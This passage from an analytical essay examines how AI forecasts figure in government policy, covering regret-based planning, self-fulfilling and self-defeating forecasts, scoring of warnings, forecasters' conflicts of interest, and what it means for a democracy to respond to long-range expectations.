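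Popper, Robert Lempert and Steven Bankes had earlier set out an alternative in a RAND book about planning for the next hundred years. Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006) describes it as combining narrative scenarios with quantitative decision methods. Analysts using this approach look for a robust policy, one that does reasonably well in many plausible futures, instead of trying to predict what the future will bring. They typically run a policy through a computer model thousands of times under different assumptions and search for the conditions in which it fails.

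A simpler way to compare policies is by regret. A policy's regret in a scenario is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest policy in that scenario. A planner finds each policy's largest regret across the scenarios, then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the table, "wait" means dealing with harm after it happens, "prepare" means paying for inspectors and stronger defences, and "restrict" means limiting the largest training runs. The costs are invented, in billions of pounds, and include both damage and lost benefits. Regrets are in brackets.

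| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Sudden leap | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 30 (15) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Prepare | 10 (10) | 15 (0) | 60 (30) | 30 |
| Restrict | 40 (40) | 45 (30) | 30 (0) | 40 |

Preparing has the smallest maximum regret, so the planner chooses it. This choice doesn't require estimating how likely a sudden leap is, but the planner does have to put lives, jobs and lost medical discoveries on a single scale and assume that only each option's maximum regret matters.

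The choice of scenarios also affects the result. Suppose the planners had imagined a more destructive leap, costing 200 if the government waits, 120 if it prepares and 50 if it restricts. The largest regrets would then be 150, 70 and 40, so the planners would choose to restrict. Deciding how bad the worst scenario should be influences the choice about as much as giving it a probability would, but outsiders are less likely to notice.

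Officials used this method to decide how much electricity capacity Great Britain should buy several years in advance. Zachary (2016) studied that decision in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* and proved a related result. If the cost functions are convex (roughly, each step away from the ideal amount costs at least as much as the one before), two "extreme" scenarios determine the answer, and the costs in the others make little difference. Likewise, moderate changes to the steady-progress column in the AI example would not alter the choice.

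A rejected policy can still affect which policy is chosen. Suppose somebody proposes a complete ban on advanced AI, which would cost 150 under slow or steady progress but only 10 after a sudden leap. The ban's largest regret is 150, so it is rejected. But it lowers the best possible cost after a leap from 30 to 10, which raises the regret of preparing in that scenario from 30 to 50. Restricting is then chosen because its largest regret is only 40, although the costs of preparing and restricting have not changed. A lobbyist who understood this could change a government's policy by proposing an option it was certain to reject.

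*The Scenario Culture* (2019) criticises the method mainly for giving unlikely scenarios as much influence as likely ones. Suppose that in the example slow progress has a 90 per cent chance and the other two scenarios have 5 per cent each. The expected cost would then be £6.5 billion for waiting, £12.75 billion for preparing and £39.75 billion for restricting. The regret method would still recommend preparing. That may be reasonable as insurance, but the planner ought to know that its expected cost is £6.25 billion higher than that of waiting.

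### Preparing without a date

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat AGI forecasts as planning cases, including the possibility that AGI arrives within a few years. Agencies would prepare for these cases without first agreeing on how likely they are, as American defence planners do for a crisis over Taiwan. Sarma and colleagues also divide policies by how much each depends on when AGI arrives.

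| Policy area | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a dangerous capability first exists, even if nobody is selling it yet |
| Research, talent and computing infrastructure | Continuously, whatever the forecasts |
| Jobs and education | When effects on employment, wages or productivity appear |

Technical expertise within government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Sarma and colleagues recommend funding all three regardless of the forecasts. They acknowledge that if the forecasts with the earliest dates are right, much of this work will not be finished in time.

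Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a related case for resilience, society's ability to withstand and adapt to harm, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a government cannot rely only on making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands. A hospital that can restore its records after a cyberattack is better off whether or not the attackers used AI, and whichever AI they used.

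Their argument also draws on how slowly organisations change. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that in some fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. If AI's effects arrive that slowly, societies have time to strengthen their defences.

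The objection to planning without forecasts is that some precautions involve too great a sacrifice to adopt without estimating how likely a risk is and when it might arise. A government can test AI systems and back up hospital records without knowing when AGI will arrive, but it needs such estimates before it can sensibly agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040, as the AI Futures Project proposes in Plan A. If superintelligence is a long way off or easy to control, the world would give up years of medical and economic progress for very little.

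The case for resilience also depends on a forecast. Kapoor and colleagues predict that AI's effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. Lifland expects that it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate a slowdown. If Lifland is right, better hospital backups won't help much against an AI that nobody can control, but if Kapoor and colleagues are right, a long pause would be a very harmful mistake.

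But ministers may not need an exact probability to choose between such policies. In the regret example, restricting costs £30 billion more than preparing under slow or steady progress and £30 billion less after a sudden leap, so it has the lower expected cost only if the chance of a leap is above 50 per cent. An adviser who puts that chance at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 35 per cent should both prefer preparing. With the more destructive leap, the threshold falls to 30 per cent, and the second adviser should prefer restricting. It is then worth paying for better forecasts, or for signposts that would show which adviser is closer to the truth.

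### Whether governments use forecasts

Officials have long said they want probabilities. According to Lawfare, Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, described policymaking in 1973 as a series of complicated bets and asked for "estimates of the relevant betting odds". Nearly four decades later, American intelligence agencies began sponsoring forecasting tournaments. Spokojny notes that trained forecasters beat professional analysts by 30 per cent in one tournament, but that the policy process "essentially ignored" the results.

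In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovation in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed national security professionals and identified three main barriers to using crowd forecasting: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and a lack of knowledge about the method. Interviews can show how insiders explain the failure, but not how much each barrier contributed, which matters because different barriers need different remedies. Conditional forecasts might interest a minister who finds ordinary ones irrelevant, as Sarma and colleagues hope, but they would help much less with an agency that sees outside forecasters as rivals.

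Scenarios have not fared much better. Popper describes how Pentagon planners develop a shared set of scenarios that all the armed services have to approve. Once they have, nobody wants to change the set, because a new scenario might make one service's programmes look less necessary. The scenarios then no longer bring uncertainty into planning, as they were supposed to. Popper also observes that governments create foresight offices "with much fanfare" and then let them wither. The offices that survive have persuaded other departments to ask for their work.

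Attempts to get forecasts into government are increasing. RAND leads a forecasting platform called INFER, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *About INFER* describes as giving officials early warnings, risk assessments and guidance on spending. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends including crowd forecasts in regular intelligence briefings. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) advises analysts to add forecasting to the techniques they already use, including scenario planning. This may provoke less resistance than trying to replace those techniques.

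These efforts do not show that ministers decide differently. Spokojny doubts that publishing good forecasts and hoping officials will read them can achieve much, because policymakers can pick the ones that support their existing views and ignore the rest. He thinks officials would take forecasts more seriously if they had to state a measurable goal for each policy and saw a probability of success beside each option. He also expects officials to resist this, because they would see forecasters as meddling in their work and might lose some authority.

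## When a public forecast changes the outcome

Officials who act on a forecast may stop it from coming true. If a health ministry reads a forecast that criminals will probably use AI to attack hospital computers next year, and pays for better defences, the attacks may fail and the forecast will look wrong. A forecast is reflexive if publishing it makes the predicted event less likely (self-defeating) or more likely (self-fulfilling).

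In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described a financially sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals cause the bank to collapse. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, has no effect on its orbit. Merton used "self-fulfilling" only for beliefs that were false at the start, and warned that the prophet will later cite events as proof of having been right all along. He also described two countries that believe war is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help bring about the war.

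Navigation apps can make self-defeating forecasts. The route an app predicts will be fastest can become congested when many drivers follow the advice (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) attributes the difference between self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts to how people respond to one another. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, while "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run.

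### Whether a public forecast can be accurate

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. Grunberg and Modigliani replied mathematically in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon published a similar reply about elections the same year. Simon considered how publishing a forecast changes the vote when voters switch to the candidate who is ahead or to the one who is behind.

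Let p be the probability a forecaster publishes for an event, and R(p) the event's true probability once people have reacted to the forecast. The forecast is accurate if R(p) = p. If R is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, then at least one accurate forecast, p*, exists.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, show why with a graph of R(p) against p and a diagonal line on which the two are equal. Because R(p) lies between 0 and 1, the graph cannot be below the diagonal at p = 0 or above it at p = 1. If the graph has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal at some point, where R(p) = p.

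Suppose that the chance of a serious AI accident next year is

R(p) = 0.6 − 0.4p

If the published forecast is zero, nobody prepares and the chance is 60 per cent. If the forecast is 100 per cent, people take every precaution and the chance falls to 20 per cent. A forecaster who publishes 60 per cent will be wrong, because the warning cuts the chance to 36 per cent. A forecast of 36 per cent is also wrong, because people take fewer precautions and the chance rises to about 46 per cent. The accurate forecast solves p = 0.6 − 0.4p, which gives p* = 0.6/1.4, or about 43 per cent. A forecaster who kept revising would approach this figure, publishing 60, 36, 46, 42 and then 43 per cent.

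If R has a jump, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose parliament has promised to ban a risky kind of AI if the official forecast of an accident reaches 50 per cent, and the ban would cut the chance of an accident from 60 to 10 per cent. Any forecast below 50 per cent leaves the chance at 60, and any forecast of 50 or more cuts it to 10, so no forecast can be accurate. This is a reason to tie policy triggers to observed events, such as an AI system passing a test, instead of to forecasts.

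### When several forecasts would be accurate

If people behave like trackers, R can be S-shaped and cross the diagonal more than once. Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to start a crash programme to build superintelligence, and each is more likely to start one if it expects the other to. The numbers below are invented.

| Published chance of a race | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
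|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual chance after publication | 5% | 10% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 90% | 95% |

Forecasts of 10, 50 and 90 per cent would all be accurate. The 50 per cent forecast is unstable, because a forecaster who published slightly less and kept revising to match the result would end up at 10. The forecaster cannot choose between 10 and 90 per cent on accuracy, because both forecasts would be equally well calibrated and have an expected Brier score of 0.09. But the choice would affect the outcome, since a race would be nine times as likely after a forecast of 90 per cent.

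The Brier score also loses its main advantage here, which is that it rewards forecasters for saying what they believe. It normally does so because forecasters cannot affect the event. In this example, a forecaster who published 50 per cent would be accurate but have an expected score of 0.25. Announcing 90 per cent and letting the governments react would improve the expected score to 0.09.

### Finding out how people will respond

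Knowing that an accurate forecast exists does not help a forecaster who doesn't know R. Palacio-Vera points out that knowing R includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, and concludes that forecasters may never find the accurate one. The theorem is also less general than it may appear. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

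Since 2020, computer scientists have studied the same problem under the name performative prediction. If a video site predicts that a viewer will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the viewer is more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways the site can make its predictions more accurate. It can learn what viewers already want, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. The site's error rate alone does not show which it has done.

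Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that an algorithm can find calibrated forecasts by publishing predictions, observing the results and adjusting. This does not require knowledge of R, and it works even if R has jumps. The algorithm randomises its forecasts. In the example of the ban, a forecaster could publish 49 per cent about 78 per cent of the time and 50 per cent otherwise. The average forecast and the average chance of an accident would then both be about 49 per cent. This can work for a hospital that predicts heart disease in thousands of patients, but there is no such series of trials for the arrival of AGI. Perdomo also shows that a perfectly calibrated forecast can explain none of the variation in outcomes, so even a forecaster with many trials may produce useless forecasts.

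### Election forecasts and turnout

The best experimental evidence on how people respond to published probabilities comes from elections. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tests whether a forecast such as "an 87 per cent chance of winning" discourages people from voting by convincing them that the result is settled.

In their first experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the preferred candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the candidate's chance of winning, and some saw both. The two figures came from the same imaginary polls, in which an expected 55 per cent of the vote meant an 87 per cent chance of winning. People who saw the 55 per cent figure expected the candidate to get 56.5 per cent of the vote, while those who saw the 87 per cent figure expected 64.6 per cent, a landslide. About one in ten apparently mistook the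 chance of winning for the share of the vote.

The second experiment was a game with 1,171 people, played over five rounds. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams at random. In each round, players could pay $1 to vote for their team. They won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw an expected vote share and a probability of winning, both of which the researchers had set at random. When the probability was 20 points away from even odds, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points, and at 40 points away it fell by 6.9. Changes in the expected vote share had no detectable effect.

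Forecasts in 2016 gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99 per cent chance of becoming president, but she lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points and Wisconsin by 0.8. Even a much smaller effect than the one in the game could have mattered in those states if it kept more of Clinton's supporters than Trump's at home. But players in the game voted by paying a small amount, without the sense of duty, campaigning or conversations with neighbours that bring people to the polls in a real election.

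Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, follows the dispute over the paper. Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said that it should not have been published because people who saw probabilities were underconfident, not overconfident. One result fits this description, since people who saw the 87 per cent figure put the candidate's chance at only about 70 per cent. But the same people expected a landslide, so they underestimated the candidate's chance of winning and overestimated the margin.

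Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen had also found that probabilities make a lead look larger, but they found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote. Westwood and colleagues had also found no significant effect in their first experiment, in which about 93 per cent of people said they would vote. Messing replied that it is easy to say you will vote, and that the effect appears only when voting means giving something up. Urminsky added that the misunderstanding is smallest in close races, where a few missing votes matter most. Gelman, a statistician, thought the null results were too noisy to be conclusive and could not say whether forecasts can change the result of an election.

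Field experiments disagree too. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed voters different polls before American governors' elections and found that beliefs about how close the race was did not affect turnout. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, found the opposite. The largest effect, cited by Westwood and colleagues, is a 12-point fall in turnout in French overseas territories that voted after exit polls had come out, but an exit poll is much more conclusive than a forecast. Forecast probabilities plausibly discourage some voters, but nobody has shown that they changed the result of an election.

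### Markets and the race to build AI

A mistake in 2018 provides unusually direct evidence that forecasts can move markets. On the night of the congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts in its live forecast, which briefly gave the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on a betting market then rose above 50 per cent and that yields on US government bonds jumped by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Some traders may have misread the same counts themselves, but financial experts saw little other news that could explain the jump.

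In technology, the standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Sarma and colleagues describe how it became a shared plan. The American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its official roadmaps, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The forecast was useful because it helped many separate firms prepare for the same date.

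Forecasts of AGI could work the same way. If investors believe AGI will arrive by 2030, they may pay for the chips and researchers that bring it closer. Sarma and colleagues think optimistic forecasts draw money and talent into AI and may speed up its development, but they do not estimate by how much. The effect would be hard to isolate, because an impressive new AI system makes both investors and forecasters more optimistic.

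Forecasts of a race are more dangerous because, as Merton argued about war, expecting one can help bring it about. A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence soon, and expects the winner to dominate, has a reason to hurry. Its rival sees this and has a reason to hurry too. US vice-president JD Vance has said, according to The Blaze, that America is probably only one or two years ahead of China in AI and may never regain its lead if China catches up. But American officials had treated technology as a contest with China for years before AGI forecasts became popular, so the forecasts may have added little to the rivalry.

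### *AI 2027* and its readers

*AI 2027* is the obvious place to look for such effects. More than a million people, including Vance, read it within a few weeks. In May 2025, the New York Times published Douthat's (2025) *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a long conversation with the forecast's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other towards superintelligence, and that there was about a 50 per cent chance that they would automate AI research by the end of 2028.

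All of this shows the scenario's reach, but its influence on decisions is mostly conjecture. When Vance discussed a possible pause in AI development, he worried that it might harm America in an arms race with China. Some people in the AI safety community concluded that the scenario had failed to persuade him, while others were encouraged that a vice-president considered a pause conceivable. Both groups may be giving the scenario too much credit, since Vance could have held the same views without reading it.

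Timing can also wrongly suggest influence. Four days after the Senate hearing, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include Vance and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Nothing in the announcement connects the task force to the testimony or to *AI 2027*. Good evidence of influence would be a memo that cites the scenario, an official who describes changing a decision because of it, or policy drafts from before and after an official read it.

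Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed to predict accurately. They also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a good future. These aims conflict if the public then steers away from the "race" ending, because that would make the prediction less accurate.

### Grading a warning that worked

The example of the AI accident shows how badly ordinary scoring can treat a useful warning.

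| Published forecast | Actual chance of an accident | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.60 |
| 43% | 43% | 0.24 |
| 60% | 36% | 0.29 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.80 |

The public is safest after the forecast with the worst score, but that is a poor reason to exaggerate. If a forecaster says every year that an accident is certain and one happens only every fifth year, people will stop listening, and the warnings will no longer reduce the risk.

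A fairer method is to ask for two forecasts. The forecaster publishes the chance of an accident if nobody takes further precautions (60 per cent in the example) and gives a trusted outsider a sealed estimate that allows for the public's reaction (36 per cent). Because nobody reacts to the sealed figure, the outsider can score it in the usual way. If people do take precautions, nobody can score the published figure, as with any conditional forecast whose condition isn't met.

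Graders can still look for evidence of the danger at the time of the warning. In Merton's story, an auditor could have examined the bank's books and found that it was solvent. If a forecaster warns that an AI model can break into hospital computers, testers can check the original version even after its developer adds safeguards. If that version could not break in, the warning was wrong, whatever precautions followed.

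Forecasters should say in advance who would have to act to change the outcome, and roughly how much difference the action would make. Otherwise, any forecaster whose prediction fails can claim that the forecast prevented the outcome. For example, the AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, so the delay could not explain why a forecast was a year too early.

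### What forecasters owe the public

Forecasters whose work may affect the outcome should state the condition each probability depends on. In the example of the two governments, "a 90 per cent chance of a race" would be accurate but misleading. It would be more honest to say that the chance is about 10 per cent if each government expects restraint and 90 per cent if each expects a race. Readers would then know that expectations are part of the cause, and the forecaster would not be choosing one of the two outcomes for them without saying so.

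They should also check how people understand the number. In the experiment by Westwood and colleagues, 8.6 per cent of people who saw only a candidate's chance of winning gave nearly the same figure for the vote share, compared with 2.1 per cent of those who saw both figures. The title *AI 2027* gave the impression that Kokotajlo and colleagues were sure of the date, and more than seven months after publication they added a note at the top to correct it.

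Conflicts of interest matter more when a forecast can move money or policy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all predicted AGI within about five years, and their companies benefit if investors believe them. Independent forecasters have incentives too. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) argues that incentives can affect how much uncertainty forecasters report, partly because calibration is so hard to check. Forecasters may prefer a confident number to attract attention or a vague one to avoid embarrassment.

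The tests that forecasters rely on can have the same problem. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark in the AI Digest's survey, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and that it became public only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's results. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, which can lead them to make the same mistakes even without financial ties.

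Complete independence from AI companies limits what forecasters can know, because the companies hold much of the best evidence and their former employees often understand it best. Kokotajlo began the Senate testimony by saying that he used to forecast AI for OpenAI and had resigned partly because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. That history gives him useful knowledge and possibly a bias against the company, and the senators could take both into account because he told them. Forecasters who hold shares in an AI company, take its money or depend on it for data should likewise disclose this beside the forecast, where readers will see it.

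## What it means for a democracy to be future-sensitive

Even an honest and well-calibrated forecast is of little use to a country whose politics would be the same if the forecast were different. A democracy is future-sensitive if a change in its well-founded expectations about long-range consequences would change its debates and decisions. This is a working definition, not an established term.

Political scientists more often use "future-regarding", which describes people, motives or actions that give weight to the interests of future people. For example, MacKenzie (2013) argues in *Future Publics* that public deliberation can favour positions that consider the potential interests of "future-others". In *The Future as a Democratic Resource*, Jonathan White, who teaches politics at the London School of Economics (LSE), argues that future-regarding politics also needs a principled vision of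 a different society.

People can be future-regarding without being future-sensitive. Townspeople who together save £1 million a year for their grandchildren care about them, but they aren't future-sensitive if they would save the same sum whether they expected floods, droughts or neither. Conversely, voters who care only about their own pensions can be future-sensitive if they follow the forecasts and change their votes when the forecasts change.

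To apply the definition, we can ask what would happen if one expectation changed and everything else stayed the same. If economists found good evidence that AI was twice as likely as they had thought to do most office work by 2035, would parties and newspapers start to argue about different things, and would the labour ministry spend its money differently? Not every new forecast has to change a decision. The ministry in the earlier example was right to fund its courses whether or not clerical vacancies fell, and a robust policy may need no change. A democracy fails the test if no well-founded change in expectations, however large, would change its debates or decisions.

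### Four test cases

| Case | Would the debate change? | Would decisions change? | Are the expectations well founded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2050 target that changes no budget | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Experts who act on forecasts without public consent | No | Yes | Yes |
| A public that weighs a long-range risk and accepts it | Yes | Yes, if the risk grew enough | Yes |
| A panic over one vivid scenario | Yes | Yes | No |

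Suppose a government promises to end net carbon emissions by 2050 but changes no tax, subsidy or building rule. If scientists then doubled their estimate of the damage from warming, ministers might speak more gravely, but the budget would stay the same. White agrees that governments can use distant targets to put off hard choices, but points out that they negotiate these targets at length and take on some inconvenient commitments. Campaigners may also be able to use the targets later. Setälä (2024) notes in *The Politics of Non‐Existence* that litigants have already gone to court to make governments revise their climate policies for the sake of future generations.

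In the second case, a regulator restricts the largest AI training runs whenever forecasters say danger is closer, although neither parliament nor the public has discussed the policy. Its decisions may follow the evidence more closely than a parliament's would, but only the regulator is future-sensitive, because citizens have had no chance to say they would rather take the risk. Delegation can solve this problem. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates to meet an inflation target, but voters can still argue about the target and parliament can change it. An AI regulator with a similar public mandate could pass the test.

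A public that knowingly accepts a risk is easy to mistake for one that ignores it. Suppose citizens hear that a technology has a 2 per cent chance of causing a grave accident by 2050, argue about it for a year, and decide that the medicines it will bring are worth the risk. An outsider sees only that the government has done nothing. But unlike a public that ignores the risk, these citizens might have decided differently if the chance had been 10 or 20 per cent. Politicians can show this by stating in advance the level of risk at which they would reconsider.

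A decision can pass the test and still be unfair. In *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, the philosopher Simon Caney argues that focusing on the short term is sometimes permissible, but becomes harmful when it leads a government to violate its responsibilities to people alive now or not yet born. He says these include leaving later generations a quality of life at least as good as people now claim for themselves. Voters could weigh a risk carefully, accept it, and still fail to meet that last responsibility.

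In the last case, a film about an AI-designed plague panics parliament into banning a whole class of biology software within a week. One test for panic is whether parliament would have done the same if experts had estimated the risk to be a tenth as high. Caney makes the related point that vivid images of suffering move people to act much more than graphs of rising seas do. A country that panics over a film may therefore ignore a danger that has stronger evidence but no film about it. A vivid scenario can still help if it leads legislators to ask for forecasts and act in proportion to them.

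### Misjudging future people and neglecting them

Setälä, a political scientist at the University of Turku, distinguishes two ways a democracy can fail future people. It can misrepresent their interests, which is a failure of judgement, or neglect them, which is a failure of motivation. Both are more likely because future people do not exist yet. Nurses or farmers can object when a politician misdescribes what they want, but nobody can object with the same authority on behalf of future people.

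Advocates of almost any cause can therefore claim to serve future people. Setälä's examples range from protecting a habitable environment, which nearly everyone accepts, to preserving particular cultural values, which people dispute, to rebuilding an empire. Lifland's disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues about pausing AI research is also largely a matter of judgement, so asking both sides to care more about future people would not settle it.

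A democracy can neglect future people in several ways. An issue may never reach the political agenda, or legislators may vote on a law without finding out what it will do in 30 years. In the clearest cases, everyone understands what future people need and agrees that it matters, but politicians ignore it because acting on it would leave an interest group or most voters worse off.

The remedies for misrepresentation are better evidence about consequences and public scrutiny of anyone who claims to speak for the future. Correcting neglect requires changing motives, for example by making distant harms concrete or giving somebody the right to demand answers on future people's behalf. Using the wrong remedy can fail or do harm. More forecasts will not move legislators who already know the facts but fear their voters. If legislators have misjudged the future, caring about it more will make them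 pursue the wrong policy with more energy.

Setälä expects discussion among a varied group of citizens to help mainly with misrepresentation, because people who disagree can correct one another. It may help less with neglect. If all the participants would have to make a sacrifice for future people, they may all find reasons to avoid it, and no one from the future can object.

It can be hard to tell whether a country's politicians lack information about the future or the motivation to act on it. A minister may truthfully say that nobody knew about a danger, but the reason may be that the ministry never paid for a study. Israel's parliament abolished its commissioner for future generations, officially over doubts that anyone could legitimately speak for them, but Setälä suggests that the real reason may have been that the commissioner had opposed powerful present interests. A practical check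 is to give politicians the missing information and see whether they use it.

### Long-range consequences of decisions made soon

Most writers on long-term politics focus on harms that appear decades after a decision. Politicians bear the burden of preventing these harms now, but someone else is in office when the benefits arrive. Caney notes that in 1981 Ronald Reagan's budget director reportedly declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in 2010".

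Politicians may not have that excuse with AI. Kokotajlo gave about even odds that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028, which is within the current US presidential term. If that forecast is right, the people in office now will face at least the first results. They will have one fewer reason to neglect the issue, but also less time to consult anyone. White told LSE (2024) that crises make time seem scarce and encourage governments to treat everything as a problem of calculation. A near date could therefore lead a country that has ignored forecasts to leave the response to experts alone.

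When change may come this soon, it is better to judge whether a consequence is long-range by whether later voters could reverse it without unreasonable difficulty or expense. Caney's example of PFASs, a group of long-lived chemicals, shows why. A regulator can approve such a chemical and a factory can start making it within months, but it then remains in people's water and blood for many years. A bad tax law may do damage just as quickly, but the next parliament can repeal it.

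Suppose a company wants to release an AI model that designs new molecules. It can publish the weights, which people who download them will keep, or run the model on its own servers, where it can turn the model off. Or the government can make the company wait a year for tests that will show whether the model is dangerous. The figures are invented and are in billions of pounds.

| Choice | If the model is safe (70%) | If it is dangerous (30%) | Expected gain |
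|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 | −20 | 1.0 |
| Run it on servers now | 10 | −2 | 6.4 |
| Wait a year for tests | 9 | 0 | 6.3 |

Waiting is far better than publishing the weights but very slightly worse than running the model on servers. The harm would arrive at the same time whether the weights were published or the model ran on servers, so the difference between those two options comes entirely from whether anyone could stop it. But irreversibility does not always favour delay. If the model would find a treatment for a fatal disease, the deaths of patients during the year of testing would also be irreversible, and the government would have to weigh them in its decision.

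Irreversible decisions also strain democracy. The losers of an election usually accept the result because they expect another chance to win. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. White argues that it weakens when people believe there is no time left for mistakes, because every election starts to feel like the final one. Decisions about AI could make that fear reasonable. A party that thinks its opponents will let one company gain permanent control over superintelligence has little reason to wait for the next election.

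### White's case against managing the future

White begins by arguing that short-sightedness cannot be the whole problem, because governments look ahead all the time. Central banks aim for inflation targets, ministries run early-warning systems, and states have emissions goals for 2050.

White's next premise is that policymakers who concentrate on numbers to reach and events to avoid treat the future as "something to manage". Policymakers with this view usually take the main structures of society as given. They might ask how many clerks will need retraining, but probably not whether people should depend on wages at all.

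White then argues that management falls to the people trained to do it. Economists and other specialists use forecasts and statistical models, so treating the future as an object of calculation, he told LSE, "tends to favour elite modes of rule". Voters can still judge whether a minister met a target, but they have little influence over the country's aims. White concludes that citizens lose the chance to choose their future. Politicians may also lose out, because once they compete on managerial skill, unelected officials can plausibly claim to have more of it.

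Management may not require experts, given how well generalists did in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. But the best forecasters are themselves a small elite, and few voters could check their work.

The direction of causation is also unclear. White speculates that officials become more preoccupied with targets as confidence in larger political programmes fades. If so, officials rely on forecasting because the parties' programmes have lost credibility, and doing less forecasting would not bring those programmes back. White's historical evidence is that, over the twentieth century, party manifestos changed from statements of values into lists of specific goals, and economists and strategists gained power inside parties of the left. This fits the argument, but much else changed in those decades.

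### What political visions are for

White thinks that visions of the future help democracy even if they never come true, partly by making the present look less inevitable. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), set in a semi-socialist America in the year 2000, sold more than a million copies and inspired a popular movement. The Populist candidate in the 1892 presidential election drew on its ideas. The novel suggested that America itself could change, while one about a just society on a faraway island might only have made readers dissatisfied with America.

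Visions of the future can also turn strangers into a political group, even when they have no shared history. *The Communist Manifesto*, for example, called on workers of all countries to unite around a society that did not exist yet.

The third use is to keep people committed while things get worse. Giving up fossil fuels may lower many people's living standards before they see any benefit. If an emissions target is the only aim, missing it may make supporters give up. People who also want better public health and a fairer economy can weigh a loss in one area against progress in another. White admits that such commitment can also keep people loyal to bad causes.

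Some sceptics think such visions are dangerous because leaders who believe they know history's final goal may dismiss present reforms as distractions and concentrate power in their own hands. The German socialist Eduard Bernstein had similar worries in 1899, when he wrote that the final goal of socialism was nothing to him and "the movement is everything". White accepts the criticism of fixed goals but thinks a party can hold open-ended principles and revise them in public. He also warns that a party without a vision lets its opponents shape the future.

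Other sceptics blame elections, because voters judge parties on what they achieve in four or five years. White replies that voters may also care whether the country is moving in the right direction, and that a party can lose an election and still change what people argue about.

A third group thinks that visionary politics is out of date because last century's utopias disappointed people, insecure work and debt keep many people busy with the present, and a growing share of voters are near the end of their lives. White gives a good reply, that nobody can know whether voters have lost interest until parties offer them a vision. His other reply, that democracy is in serious trouble if these sceptics are right, is weaker because it assumes that democracy needs such visions. He cites research finding that more people abstain when parties offer no principled alternatives, but this supports a milder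 claim.

### Knowing which futures are reachable

But citizens cannot choose well among futures without knowing which ones they can reach. Suppose one party promises a new office job to every clerk who loses one, and another promises a shorter working week, paid for by a tax on AI companies. If AI will soon be able to do the new office jobs too, people who vote for the first party will get neither the jobs nor the shorter week. An early version of the AI Futures Project's "Plan A" had a similar fault because it relied on checks that were not yet possible.

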